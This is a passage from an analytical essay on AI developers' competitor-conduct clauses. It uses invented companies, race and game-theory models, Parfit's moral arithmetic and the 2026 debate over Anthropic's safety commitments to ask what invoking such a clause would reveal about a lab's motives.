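With independent risks and two careless rivals, the total risk is 19 percent if Larch stops and 22.2 percent if it proceeds with strong safeguards. Larch therefore has to make its rivals safer to justify proceeding. If it lowers each rival's risk to *r*, it breaks even when (1 − *r*)² × 0.96 = 0.81, so *r* is about 8.1 percent. Larch's research and influence would have to reduce the risk at both Sorrel and Alder by almost a fifth.

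| If Larch proceeds with | Total risk if rivals stay at 10% each | Level each rival must reach for Larch to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Very strong safeguards (1% risk) | 19.8% | 9.5% |
| Strong safeguards (4% risk) | 22.2% | 8.1% |
| Weak safeguards (10% risk) | 27.1% | 5.1% |

A very safe developer needs only a little influence to justify its place in the race, while one with weak safeguards has to cut its rivals' risk almost in half. Larch might say that it can keep up only by loosening its safeguards, and so must choose between weak safeguards and stopping. It would then have to meet the much harder condition in the bottom row.

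A developer may not have this much influence. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, another LessWrong post, points out that Meta published a safety framework 17 months after Anthropic. If AI has doubled the pace of research, companies make nearly three years of normal progress in those 17 months. The post also distinguishes creating pressure to be safer from ensuring that nobody acts unsafely. If Sorrel follows Larch's example and Alder does not, Sorrel's risk has to fall to 6.25 percent for Larch to break even.

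Larch could even make its rivals more dangerous by staying in the lead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who fell behind developed AI less safely. People's behaviour in a game is a poor guide to the size of this effect at real companies, but a company losing customers and staff to a leader could plausibly feel similar pressure.

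On the other hand, research may spread faster than policies. If Larch found a reliable way to detect sabotage and published it, Sorrel could use it at once without first agreeing to a safety framework. Larch may need the most capable models to make such a discovery, because weaker models may not show the behavior it wants to study. This is a good reason to have strong models for research but a weaker reason to train ever stronger ones, since Larch would keep its existing models if it stopped training.

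### When every developer reasons this way

So far Larch has made its choice while its rivals' safeguards stayed the same or improved. But Sorrel and Alder can use the argument too. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams choosing their safety precautions during a race.

Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values a disaster at 0, its own success at 1, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams.

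Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one of *n* teams reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning goes up by about ε/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains about ε*se*/*μ*. But it already had a 1 in *n* chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop reducing their safety when the gain equals the cost:

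*s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1

If *μ* and the enmity *e* are both 1, the chance of a disaster is 50 percent with two teams, 67 percent with three and 80 percent with five. Halving the enmity with three teams lowers the chance to 33 percent. Every team in this model weighs the danger correctly and counts a disaster as a total loss, but the risk is still high because each team takes the others' choices as given.

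The danger can also increase when teams know more about each other. If all capabilities are public, the leader is only as careful as its lead allows, and with three teams the risk rises from 67 to 75 percent. This is a difficulty for clauses that require developers to find out how capable their rivals are. However, the result concerns only knowledge of capabilities, and evidence that a rival is careful could reduce the danger.

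Armstrong and colleagues assume a race with a single finish, in which each team chooses its precautions once and only the winner's safety matters. Real companies can change their safeguards every month, and governments can intervene. The percentages are therefore not reliable forecasts, but the pressure to cut precautions is real enough to worry developers. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, has warned that "race conditions" can drive reckless decisions, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

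Safeguards could also decline gradually. Suppose Larch, Sorrel and Alder start with strong safeguards, and each disregards any increase of less than one percentage point in the total risk. They take turns raising their own risk one point at a time, from 4 percent to 10 percent. Each of the 18 steps adds less than a point to the total, but together they raise it from 11.5 to 27.1 percent. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic.

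The companies would be more likely to notice this if they always compared their models with the same baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available.

### Parfit on acts that seem to make no difference

An example in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) supports thinking about marginal risk. Four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform. A fifth could join them, or go elsewhere and save ten other people. If the lives saved were divided equally among the five, the fifth would get credit for twenty by joining. But the miners would survive anyway, so the fifth person should save the ten. Parfit concluded that we should judge an act by the difference it makes, not by its share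 of the total effect. It would therefore be a mistake to condemn Larch simply by assigning it a third of the risk.

But people can also go wrong by looking only at the difference each act makes. Suppose two people shoot someone at the same moment, and either shot alone would have been fatal. Neither shooter made a difference, since the victim would have died anyway, yet it is absurd to say that neither did wrong. Parfit's answer was that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. Two companies that each sell an attacker an unfiltered model are in a similar position.

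Courts have faced a version of this problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each employer could say that the worker would have fallen ill without the exposure at its mine. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every employer liable.

Parfit also described a case that favors the marginal-risk argument. Someone has drunk poison and will die painfully within minutes. Another person can save a third person's life, but only by an act that would immediately and painlessly kill the poisoned person. Parfit thought the act would be right because it saves a life and the poisoned person is about to die anyway. A developer could make the same argument for proceeding if its rivals were certain to cause a catastrophe and it could do some good first. In the three-company example, though,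 there is an 81 percent chance that two careless rivals will cause no catastrophe.

Another of the mistakes is to ignore very small chances when the stakes are high. A nuclear engineer might dismiss a one-in-a-million chance that a component will fail on any given day and cause a disaster. But if there are many reactors, each with many such components, a disaster will happen fairly soon. A developer makes the same mistake if it dismisses each small loosening of its safeguards as negligible.

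Parfit later changed his mind about part of this. In *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft, he argued that we never need to appeal to what a group does together, because the effects of single acts are enough if each person considers what others might do. Suppose restraint would help if enough others joined in. Even a slight chance that they will is a reason to restrain oneself when doing so requires no sacrifice, but when it does require one, it matters how likely the others are to join.

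The marginal-risk argument gives a developer a way to decide whether to adopt safeguards against misuse. Suppose Larch and Sorrel are the only developers, and both sell unfiltered models. If both add filters, the risk from misuse falls from 10 to 4 percent, but if only one does, it stays at 10 percent. Adding filters would also mean Larch does less safety research, a loss it considers as bad as one percentage point of risk. Larch should therefore add filters if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 6 chance that Sorrel will too.

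Philosophers still argue about the two shooters. According to *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004), Frank Jackson denies that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, are wrong to consider only the effects of single acts. Eggleston defends Parfit's original view. The dispute matters most for misuse. For automated research, Larch's loosening adds about five points of risk on its own, so both views count against it.

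### Prisoner's dilemmas and assurance games

Whether developers can escape the collective problem depends on what each would do if it knew the other would have strong safeguards. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better with weak safeguards whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both had strong ones. In an assurance game, each prefers strong safeguards if the other has them, and weak ones only if the other's are weak. The table gives invented payoffs for Larch, and Sorrel's are symmetric.

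| Safeguards | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both strong | 3 | 4 |
| Only Larch strong | 0 | 0 |
| Only Sorrel strong | 4 | 3 |
| Both weak | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, Larch gains a point by being careless whatever it expects Sorrel to do. In the assurance game, Larch's best choice depends on *p*, the chance that Sorrel will be careful. Larch can expect 4*p* points from strong safeguards and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) from weak ones, so it should be careful if *p* is more than one half.

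A conditional commitment can be enough in an assurance game. If Larch promises strong safeguards on the condition that Sorrel has them too, Sorrel gets its best outcome by accepting. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes this argument about the United States and China, claiming that both would prefer not to race to superintelligence once they take the dangers seriously. The promise must be credible, and each side must be able to see whether the other is keeping its word.

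In a prisoner's dilemma, the same promise is not enough, because once Sorrel has adopted strong safeguards, Larch does better by breaking its word. The companies need a law or contract that punishes cheating, or leaders who keep their promises even when they would do better by breaking them. Parfit thought trustworthy people could solve the problem with a joint agreement that takes effect only if everyone joins, but that unanimity would be hard to get in a large group.

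Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can also reward each other's care and punish carelessness later. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) notes that repetition can make a prisoner's dilemma more like an assurance game, but warns that rapid progress could make AI development more like a game played once. This is a particular concern for automated research, since a company that gets far enough ahead in one round may not care how its rivals respond in the next.

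Anthropic's promise to match its competitors when all of them have strong safety measures suits an assurance game. A loosening clause is also conditional, but it takes effect when a rival is careless. It could deter Sorrel from weakening its safeguards if Sorrel expected Larch and Alder to follow and feared the result. If Sorrel weakened them anyway, the clause would increase the risk further. In the three-company example, the risk rises from 11.5 to 17.1 percent if only Sorrel loosens its safeguards, and to 27.1 percent if the others follow.

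It is unclear which game AI companies are playing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) analyzes a similar choice between two states that can race to superintelligence or pause. If the states fear losing control of AI enough, both prefer to pause whatever the other does. If they fear it somewhat less, they are in an assurance game, where each prefers to pause only if the other does. If they fear losing control less than they fear the other state winning, both race. The leader may also pause while the state behind it races to catch up.

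Roussel and colleagues find that racing is most tempting when the two sides are nearly level, the winner gains a great deal, and both are confident that the technology is possible. The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and automated research makes the gains from winning look larger and more certain. These conditions push the companies toward a prisoner's dilemma. Greater fear of losing control pushes them away from one, so evidence that the danger is real could encourage cooperation more than another promise would.

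Some developers may not want everyone to be careful. In the race experiment, two players who are always unsafe each expect a payoff of 68, reduced by their chance of losing everything, while two who are always safe each expect 59. Both do better by being safe only if that chance is above about 13 percent. A developer that believed the danger was smaller would have no reason to accept a conditional commitment, even if its rivals kept theirs.

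## Whether invoking a clause would refute the case for safety-motivated labs

Anthropic's founders did not think the danger was small, but Amodei writes that they expected the company to lower the total risk from AI, compared with a world without it. If Anthropic proceeds with weak safeguards because its rivals do, the damage to the founders' case will depend on how they expected the company to lower the risk. Anthropic and Amodei, its chief executive, have given at least five reasons for expecting it to do so. Several appear in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which came out six months before the company's first safety framework.

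| Reason for having a safety-motivated lab | What one would expect at the research automation threshold | Effect of an invocation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research needs frontier models | The lab uses its strongest models for safety work first | Fits if it does, strains if they mainly build their successors |
| Careful builders are better than careless ones | Its safeguards stay well above its rivals' | Fits as long as they do |
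| A good example raises standards | Rivals copy its safeguards | Strains |
| A leading lab can influence policy and warn credibly | It admits the danger and asks for binding rules | Fits if a plain warning comes with it, otherwise strains |
| A leading lab can hold back when it matters most | It slows down | Contradicts |

### Research on the strongest models

In 2023 Anthropic argued that some dangers might not appear until AI systems were close to human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. If future models turned out to be very dangerous, researchers would also need large models to prove it. Anthropic acknowledged a difficult trade-off, because research done for safety could hasten the deployment of dangerous technology. As an example of how to handle this, it cited its use of the first version of Claude, trained in the spring of 2022, for safety research before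 offering it to the public.

A lab that followed this example at the research automation threshold would use its best model for safety work first. Invoking the clause to keep the model running for that work would fit the reason well, but not if the lab mainly used the model to build a stronger one. The reason also doesn't support weaker security, since safety researchers gain little except convenience from a model that is easier to steal.

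The need to study strong models is a weaker justification for training ever stronger ones, since a lab that stops training can still study the models it has. The lab could answer that the next model may behave differently, as Anthropic argued in 2023. But that will be true of every model, so a lab that accepts this answer will never decide that a model is strong enough to stop.

### Careful builders and careless ones

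Amodei argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on its developers' choices. If he is right and several companies can build it, it is better for careful ones to be among them. Anthropic has called this "a calculated bet". A forum commenter, kouteiheika, quoted that passage with scorn because of the company's work for the Pentagon and Palantir.

Invoking a clause does the least damage to the argument that a safety-motivated lab is a safer builder than its rivals, because that argument is only comparative. Suppose Sorrel has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and Larch has a 4 percent chance. If Larch invokes its clause by citing Sorrel's carelessness and lets its own risk rise to 7 percent, it is still the safer builder. The argument would fail only if Larch became as dangerous as Sorrel.

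But when Larch builds a system that Sorrel would otherwise have built, it now reduces risk by three percentage points instead of six. Larch also usually builds its system in addition to Sorrel's, not in place of it, so it has to offset the risk it adds. The break-even arithmetic for the three invented companies showed that this is much harder with weak safeguards.

### Raising standards by example

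Amodei describes how the race to the top works. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates have done so, other companies become much more interested in the practice. Companies can also copy the safety techniques Anthropic publishes.

An invocation could set off the same process in reverse. If Larch drops its internal monitoring because Sorrel has none, new recruits can no longer tell Sorrel that they chose Larch for its monitoring. Sorrel also learns that even its most careful competitor found the practice too expensive. After Anthropic rewrote its policy, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, warned in *AI Safety Newsletter #69* of a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development then gives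 companies a reason to loosen them further.

The evidence that one company's example raises other companies' standards is mixed. In the summer of 2026 the Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, crediting its broader tests and its work with outside testers. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth overall, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a mostly critical analysis, accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. But Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the same index as evidence of decline. One finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all gradually abandoned earlier bans on military uses. That has little to do with safeguards against catastrophe, but it suggests that companies can also follow one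 another in lowering standards. The rankings cannot show how much of either change Anthropic caused, since new laws and public pressure affected every company.

A lab could limit the damage by publishing a careful comparison of its own safeguards with its rivals'. Sorrel might then have to explain to customers and regulators why it had no monitoring.

If a company can set a good example only while it leads, Larch has an excuse for loosening its safeguards to stay ahead. Amodei writes in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent when the company is not the leader, though less powerfully. Anthropic has not been consistent about this. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticized the company for commenting that "you can't do safety from second place" after the White House announced an accord on superintelligence.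 Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled this and a few other matters better. His footnote seems closer to the truth, because most of the channels he describes, such as published research and the preferences of job candidates, do not require a lead.

### Influence and warnings

*Core views* says that if safety turns out to be nearly or completely impossible, Anthropic would gather the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. If the problem were only close to hopeless, prevention could include halting AI progress while researchers worked on it. The document adds that Anthropic should always act as if it might be in such a situation unless it has enough evidence otherwise.

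An invocation could be a warning of this kind. Suppose Anthropic announced that its newest model posed an unacceptable risk, and that it was continuing only because two rivals were close behind with worse protections. The admission would be against the company's own interests, which is a good reason to believe it, although people might find it easier to ignore a company that warns of a danger and then carries on. An invocation in vague language about "the competitive landscape" would waste the opportunity to warn people.

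Anthropic's record of influencing policy supports both sides. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei said the company played a key role in passing California's SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular, and had argued for a stronger version. But in October 2026 someone leaked a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted for a few congressional offices. The bill would have overridden much state law, and Mowshowitz thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas about slowing down were too new to put into legislative language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that when a company circulates a bill, people understand it to be asking for that bill. By the end of November Amodei was asking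 for much more, including auditing, embedded evaluators and a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that Anthropic's warnings are plain enough. His *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) describes a September television interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject, and came closest to an answer when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Amodei may believe that, but it would then be awkward for Anthropic to publish a Risk Report a few months later admitting that the industry was imposing a high risk of catastrophe and citing this as a reason to continue.

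### Holding back at the critical moment

A lab in the lead has time to stop and make its model safe while the others catch up. Before it had a safety framework, Anthropic said it planned to commit to developing models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. Amodei still writes that keeping control of AI depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to "hold it back when something looks wrong".

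CA23 argues that Anthropic's conduct reveals this kind of strategy, in which Anthropic races to build the most capable AI it believes it can control, then pauses and uses up its lead on alignment research before going further. The pause would come around the research automation threshold, before AI systems are improving one another too fast for people to follow. A lab that invoked a clause at that point would be refusing to pause for alignment research, which was its reason for wanting the lead.

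The lab might say that its lead was too short to be useful. CA23 expects Anthropic to have a lead of less than a month. Such a short lead may be a good excuse for proceeding, but it also suggests that the lead was a poor reason to join the race.

Suppose Larch has a 20 percent chance of reaching the threshold three months ahead of its rivals, and otherwise has no lead. Its place in the race then allows an average of 0.6 months of caution, or about 18 days. If Larch's participation makes everyone reach the threshold more than 18 days sooner, the world has less time to prepare than it would have had without Larch. This comparison is a little unfair to Larch, because safety researchers may learn more in a day with the dangerous model than in a week beforehand. Larch would still have to show that 18 days at the threshold were worth more than all the time the world lost because Larch competed.

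Invoking a clause would do less damage to the case for safety-motivated labs if the lab had already held back for a while. If Anthropic invoked one later, it could at least point to its six-week training delay as an earlier attempt at restraint.

### The case for refutation

Critics of safety-motivated labs can compare them to an insurance company that pays every small claim and refuses the large one. People who supported Anthropic accepted that its talented researchers would make AI more capable and that another strong competitor would join the race. In return, they expected restraint when AI became truly dangerous. If the restraint never comes, the company's good research and careful reports are little comfort.

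Invoking the clause would look worse because Anthropic has moved in this direction before. Shaya Zarkesh, an early employee who led an internal research infrastructure team, left the company in the summer of 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) writes that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually saw progress toward recursive self-improvement as desirable. Ruben Bloom, an outside critic whom Mowshowitz quotes on the February rewrite, describes a similar pattern. Bloom says that in 2022 Anthropic employees offered the company's commitment not to push the frontier as a reason to worry less. After Anthropic abandoned that commitment, he says, they pointed to the Responsible Scaling Policy, which did not hold either.

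Zarkesh was disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that might make Anthropic fall behind. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September. Fortune (2026) reported Coxon's complaint that both companies were more focused on beating each other and their global competitors than on safety.

Another objection is that the rationale for such a lab may justify any conduct. Larch can present stopping as restraint, or continuing as a way to keep a more careless company from taking the lead. It can warn the public and call this honesty, or stay quiet and say it is preserving its influence. Because its supporters can explain any of these choices, nothing Larch does gives them a reason to change their minds. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes Anthropic's approach as a "middle way" between refusing to build AI and building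 it recklessly fast, a description that fits a very wide range of speeds.

Some of Anthropic's defenders once made a falsifiable prediction. Evan Hubinger thought there was a substantial chance that the company's commitments would at some point force it to pause. Oliver Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026, after Anthropic had dropped its unconditional commitments, the market stood at about zero. Amodei's promise to stop if nobody can build AI safely rules out continuing only if Anthropic itself comes to believe that nobody can. Matuschak, an early reader of *Core views*, had raised this difficulty in notes headed *Anthropic*, pointing out that the company did not discuss the incentives of its founders, funders or staff, who would all face enormous pressure to accelerate.

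### The Center for AI Safety's statement

The best-known version of the case against Anthropic is *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety organized. It appeared on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading in an offering that raised more than $81 billion. The statement accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI first, despite its warnings that people could lose control of such systems and that they could put too much power in a few hands. It says Anthropic uses its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public, although it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for self-serving regulation. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

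The Center for AI Safety made its charges more specific in an accompanying announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) summarizes the charges that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, that in February it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills.

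The word "quietly" is only partly fair. Anthropic announced the February rewrite, explained it at length and drew considerable criticism for it. "Quietly" better describes the 2024 footnote, which Anthropic left out of its list of changes. The complaint that Anthropic warned of a danger while selling it to investors is harder to answer, though securities law would have required the company to describe both the opportunity and the risk.

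The signatories are unusually varied. They include Soares, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said they disagree about almost everything but all see a threat in "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". Their variety is good evidence that many informed people distrust Anthropic, but weak evidence about what the company should do at the threshold, because someone like Verdon presumably does not want it to slow down. The statement also came out twelve days before Anthropic announced its delays, so the signatories could not take that announcement into account.

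### The case for fit

Anthropic's defenders can first argue that invoking the clause would not break a promise, because Anthropic announced the condition beforehand. Every version of its policy has described some circumstances in which other developers' behavior would change what Anthropic does, and since 2024 those circumstances have included ordinary competition.

The condition also follows from the reason for founding the company. Anthropic's founders assumed that others would build powerful AI whatever they did. If they had thought that abstaining on their own would make the world safe, they could have chosen not to found the company in 2021. On this view, invoking the clause shows that Anthropic still holds that assumption, and it would be odder if the company now let less careful developers take the lead.

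The researcher davidad made a version of this argument after the February rewrite. According to davidad, voluntary slowdowns were a nice idea in 2024, when they might have been small steps toward a multilateral agreement, but such an agreement was no longer plausible. In the conditions of 2026, davidad concluded, "racing is the right move", both for profit and for the chances of most people now alive. Sam Bowman of Anthropic endorsed the part about voluntary commitments.

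That argument is much weaker than it was a few months ago. By the end of November, the leading American companies had endorsed a slower pace, the White House accord had called for outside evaluators across the industry, and OpenAI and Anthropic had each held something back. An agreement may still be unlikely, but a lab that invoked a clause in early 2027 would have to show that its rivals were still unwilling to stop, not just repeat what davidad said the previous spring.

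Amodei relies more on the company's record. In reply to Calvin, he listed decisions from the previous year that he said had cost Anthropic money, including strict biological safeguards, a delay to its Mythos model, a refusal to sell to Chinese companies and a clash with the US Department of War. He was proud of the overall record, and said that much of what Calvin criticized followed from a theory of change the company had held for years. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

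How far the announcement excuses Anthropic depends on who is complaining. An engineer who joined in the autumn of 2023 could read in the policy that other companies' dangerous models did not make Anthropic's acceptable, and would have reason to feel misled if Anthropic went ahead because of a careless rival. Someone who joined in the summer of 2026 would not, because they could already read Appendix A.

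In the argument over the rewrite, the commenter 1a3orn noticed that critics tended to talk about promises and duties, while defenders talked about consequences. Habryka, who wanted Anthropic held accountable for a promise it was right to abandon, thought both sides had a point. Both kinds of argument would also apply if Anthropic invoked the clause. The advance notice answers the charge that Anthropic broke its current commitment, but it does not show that Anthropic was right about its rivals.

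### Sincere and commercial labs

An observer can treat an invocation as evidence about a lab's motives. Suppose a lab is either sincere, meaning it would give up a great deal of money to prevent a catastrophe, or commercial, meaning it uses safety to attract customers and staff and drops it when it becomes expensive. The observer starts with even odds. The numbers that follow are invented.

In a race with careless rivals, even a sincere lab would often invoke its clause, for the reasons Anthropic gives. Suppose a sincere lab would do so with probability 0.6 and a commercial lab with probability 0.9. If an observer who thinks the two are equally likely learns only that the lab has invoked its clause, the odds that it is commercial move from even to 3 to 2, and the probability rises from 50 to 60 percent. Both sides would probably treat the event as decisive, even though it changes the probability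 by only 10 percentage points.

An observer learns much more from whether the lab met the clause's conditions than from whether it invoked the clause. For OpenAI, these conditions would include rigorously confirming what the rival had done and keeping its own safeguards better than the rival's. Anthropic would have to publish its comparison with competitors and, if marginal risk had played a major role, get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Suppose a sincere lab has a 10% chance of ignoring such conditions and a commercial one has a 60% chance. Seeing a lab ignore them would then multiply the odds that it is commercial by six.

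| What the lab does | Chance if sincere | Chance if commercial | Resulting chance that it is commercial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not invoke the clause | 0.4 | 0.1 | 20% |
| Invokes it and meets the conditions | 0.5 | 0.3 | 38% |
| Invokes it with the conditions unmet | 0.1 | 0.6 | 86% |
| Invokes it, nothing else known | 0.6 | 0.9 | 60% |

On these numbers, invoking a clause is mild evidence that the lab is sincere if it meets the conditions, but strong evidence that the lab is commercially motivated if it ignores them.

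People who trust the lab and people who distrust it would revise their views in the same direction but still disagree. If they learned that the conditions were unmet, someone who had thought it 20 percent likely that the lab was commercially motivated would move to 60 percent, and someone who had started at 80 percent would move to 96. If they learned only that the lab had invoked the clause, they would move to 27 and 86 percent, about as far apart as before. This may be why the same event looks like a betrayal to Anthropic's critics and a routine application of policy to its supporters.

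The example also shows why a sincere lab should want strict conditions. If every lab would meet the conditions, an observer learns nothing when a lab meets them, and the chance that the lab is commercial stays at 60 percent. Anthropic's Appendix A is weak in this respect because Anthropic does not have to satisfy any test before declining to delay when a careless competitor is close behind. It would have to prove its good faith in some other way.

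Dividing labs into sincere and commercial leaves out labs that are sincere but biased, a possibility that Zarkesh's letter gives reason to consider. Zarkesh believes that Amodei cares immensely about the world and that Anthropic selects altruistic people. But if they distrust their competitors, they have an altruistic reason to keep Anthropic ahead, which makes compromises easier to justify. A lab like this would not cheat knowingly, but it might persuade itself on thin evidence that a rival was careless. The chance that its invocation fails to meet the clause's conditions might then be, say, 0.4. If the observer thinks the three kinds of lab equally likely at first, an invocation with unmet conditions leaves a 9 percent chance that the lab is sincere and clear-sighted, 36 percent that it is sincere but biased, and 55 percent that it is commercial. The difference between the last two may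 not matter much to anyone who has to live with the result.

### Observations that would separate the hypotheses

The details of an invocation would therefore matter more than the fact that it happened. Six details are worth checking, though a commercial lab could imitate some of them.

| Observation | Why a sincere lab would do it | How a commercial lab could imitate it |
|---|---|---|
| It meets its conditions and shows the evidence | It wants others to be able to check | Publish a selective summary |
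| It bears real costs | It values safety more than the money | Choose costs that are cheap or good publicity |
| It keeps its safeguards above its rivals' | It loosens only what it must | Compare itself with the worst company |
| Its board approves | It wants someone to be able to refuse | Appoint agreeable directors |
| It admits high absolute risk in public | It wants governments to act | Bury the admission in a legal filing |
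| It restores its safeguards once rivals improve | The excuse has gone | Find another careless rival |

The last of these may be the most informative. Suppose Larch drops its identity checks in March because Sorrel has none, and Sorrel introduces them in September. Larch's stated reason no longer applies, but some of the public attention has faded and customers have got used to the easier process. A commercial lab would be tempted to leave the checks off. Whether Larch restores them would therefore be evidence of its motives, but that evidence would arrive only months after the decision to drop them.

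Costs can make a lab look either less or more committed to safety than it is. Calvin's complaints included Anthropic's $500 billion of computing deals and its heavy spending on using AI to accelerate its own research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and predated his call for a slower pace. That is reasonable as far as it goes, but it means that observers should look at what Anthropic buys and builds from now on. They should also give more weight to costs that bring no publicity. When a chief executive announces a delay in an essay, the lab's improved reputation offsets some of the lost money. A lab that quietly turns down a profitable use of a model gets no such benefit, and only an evaluator working inside the company would know about the decision.

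A listed company has to describe its risks to investors, so an admission of high risk in its prospectus is weak evidence of candor. The same admission at the top of a product announcement would be stronger evidence.

Counting the six observations separately would be a mistake, because a company with competent lawyers could arrange three of them (the published evidence, the board's approval and the admission of risk) in the same week. For someone who began undecided, six independent observations, each twice as likely from a sincere lab, would make the odds 64 to 1 that a lab showing all of them was sincere. If the three that lawyers could arrange together count as one, the odds fall to 16 to 1, which is still about 94 percent.

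### Whether founding the lab was a good idea

Even if Anthropic were certain to be sincere, that would not settle whether its founders should have started it. Zarkesh thinks they were sincere but still finds the company's net effect on the world hard to justify. The letter gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for its recent sacrifices, its research and its work on regulation. But Zarkesh believes that the company accelerated the race by pushing the frontier, helped Chinese developers who trained their models on Claude's outputs, and pressured OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement.

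Conversely, a lab with poor motives could make the world safer by existing. If it cared only about money, it might publish a method for detecting sabotage because the method impressed corporate customers, and every other developer might then adopt it.

An invocation is therefore mainly evidence about the lab's motives. It bears on the founders' decision only by showing which of the expected benefits have arrived. If Anthropic failed to hold back at the threshold, its defenders would lose one of their five reasons and would have to rely more on its research, its influence and the quality of its safeguards. Whether those would be enough depends partly on how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without Anthropic. Nobody can observe that, so reasonable people will probably keep disagreeing even if they agree about everything the company has done.

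Even if the founders were wrong to start Anthropic in 2021, it would not follow that Anthropic should close now. Closing would not slow the rivals it has already spurred on, and the company would lose whatever influence it has. Soares does not claim to know what people in this position should do. He is confident only that anyone who takes on the responsibility of building superintelligence must also do everything they can "to change the circumstances" that make building it seem necessary.

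OpenAI recently published figures on how well its base models predict text. Companies normally guard these figures closely because they show how fast their training is improving. Zarkesh sees the disclosure as a gesture of goodwill, since OpenAI had no assurance that competitors would do the same, but accepts that OpenAI may have expected rules based on such figures to suit it. Zarkesh argues that Anthropic has an incentive to stay suspicious of its competitors, because a more charitable view would make its own acceleration harder to justify. The same incentive would affect any decision to invoke a competitor-conduct clause, because Anthropic would itself judge whether its rivals were careless.
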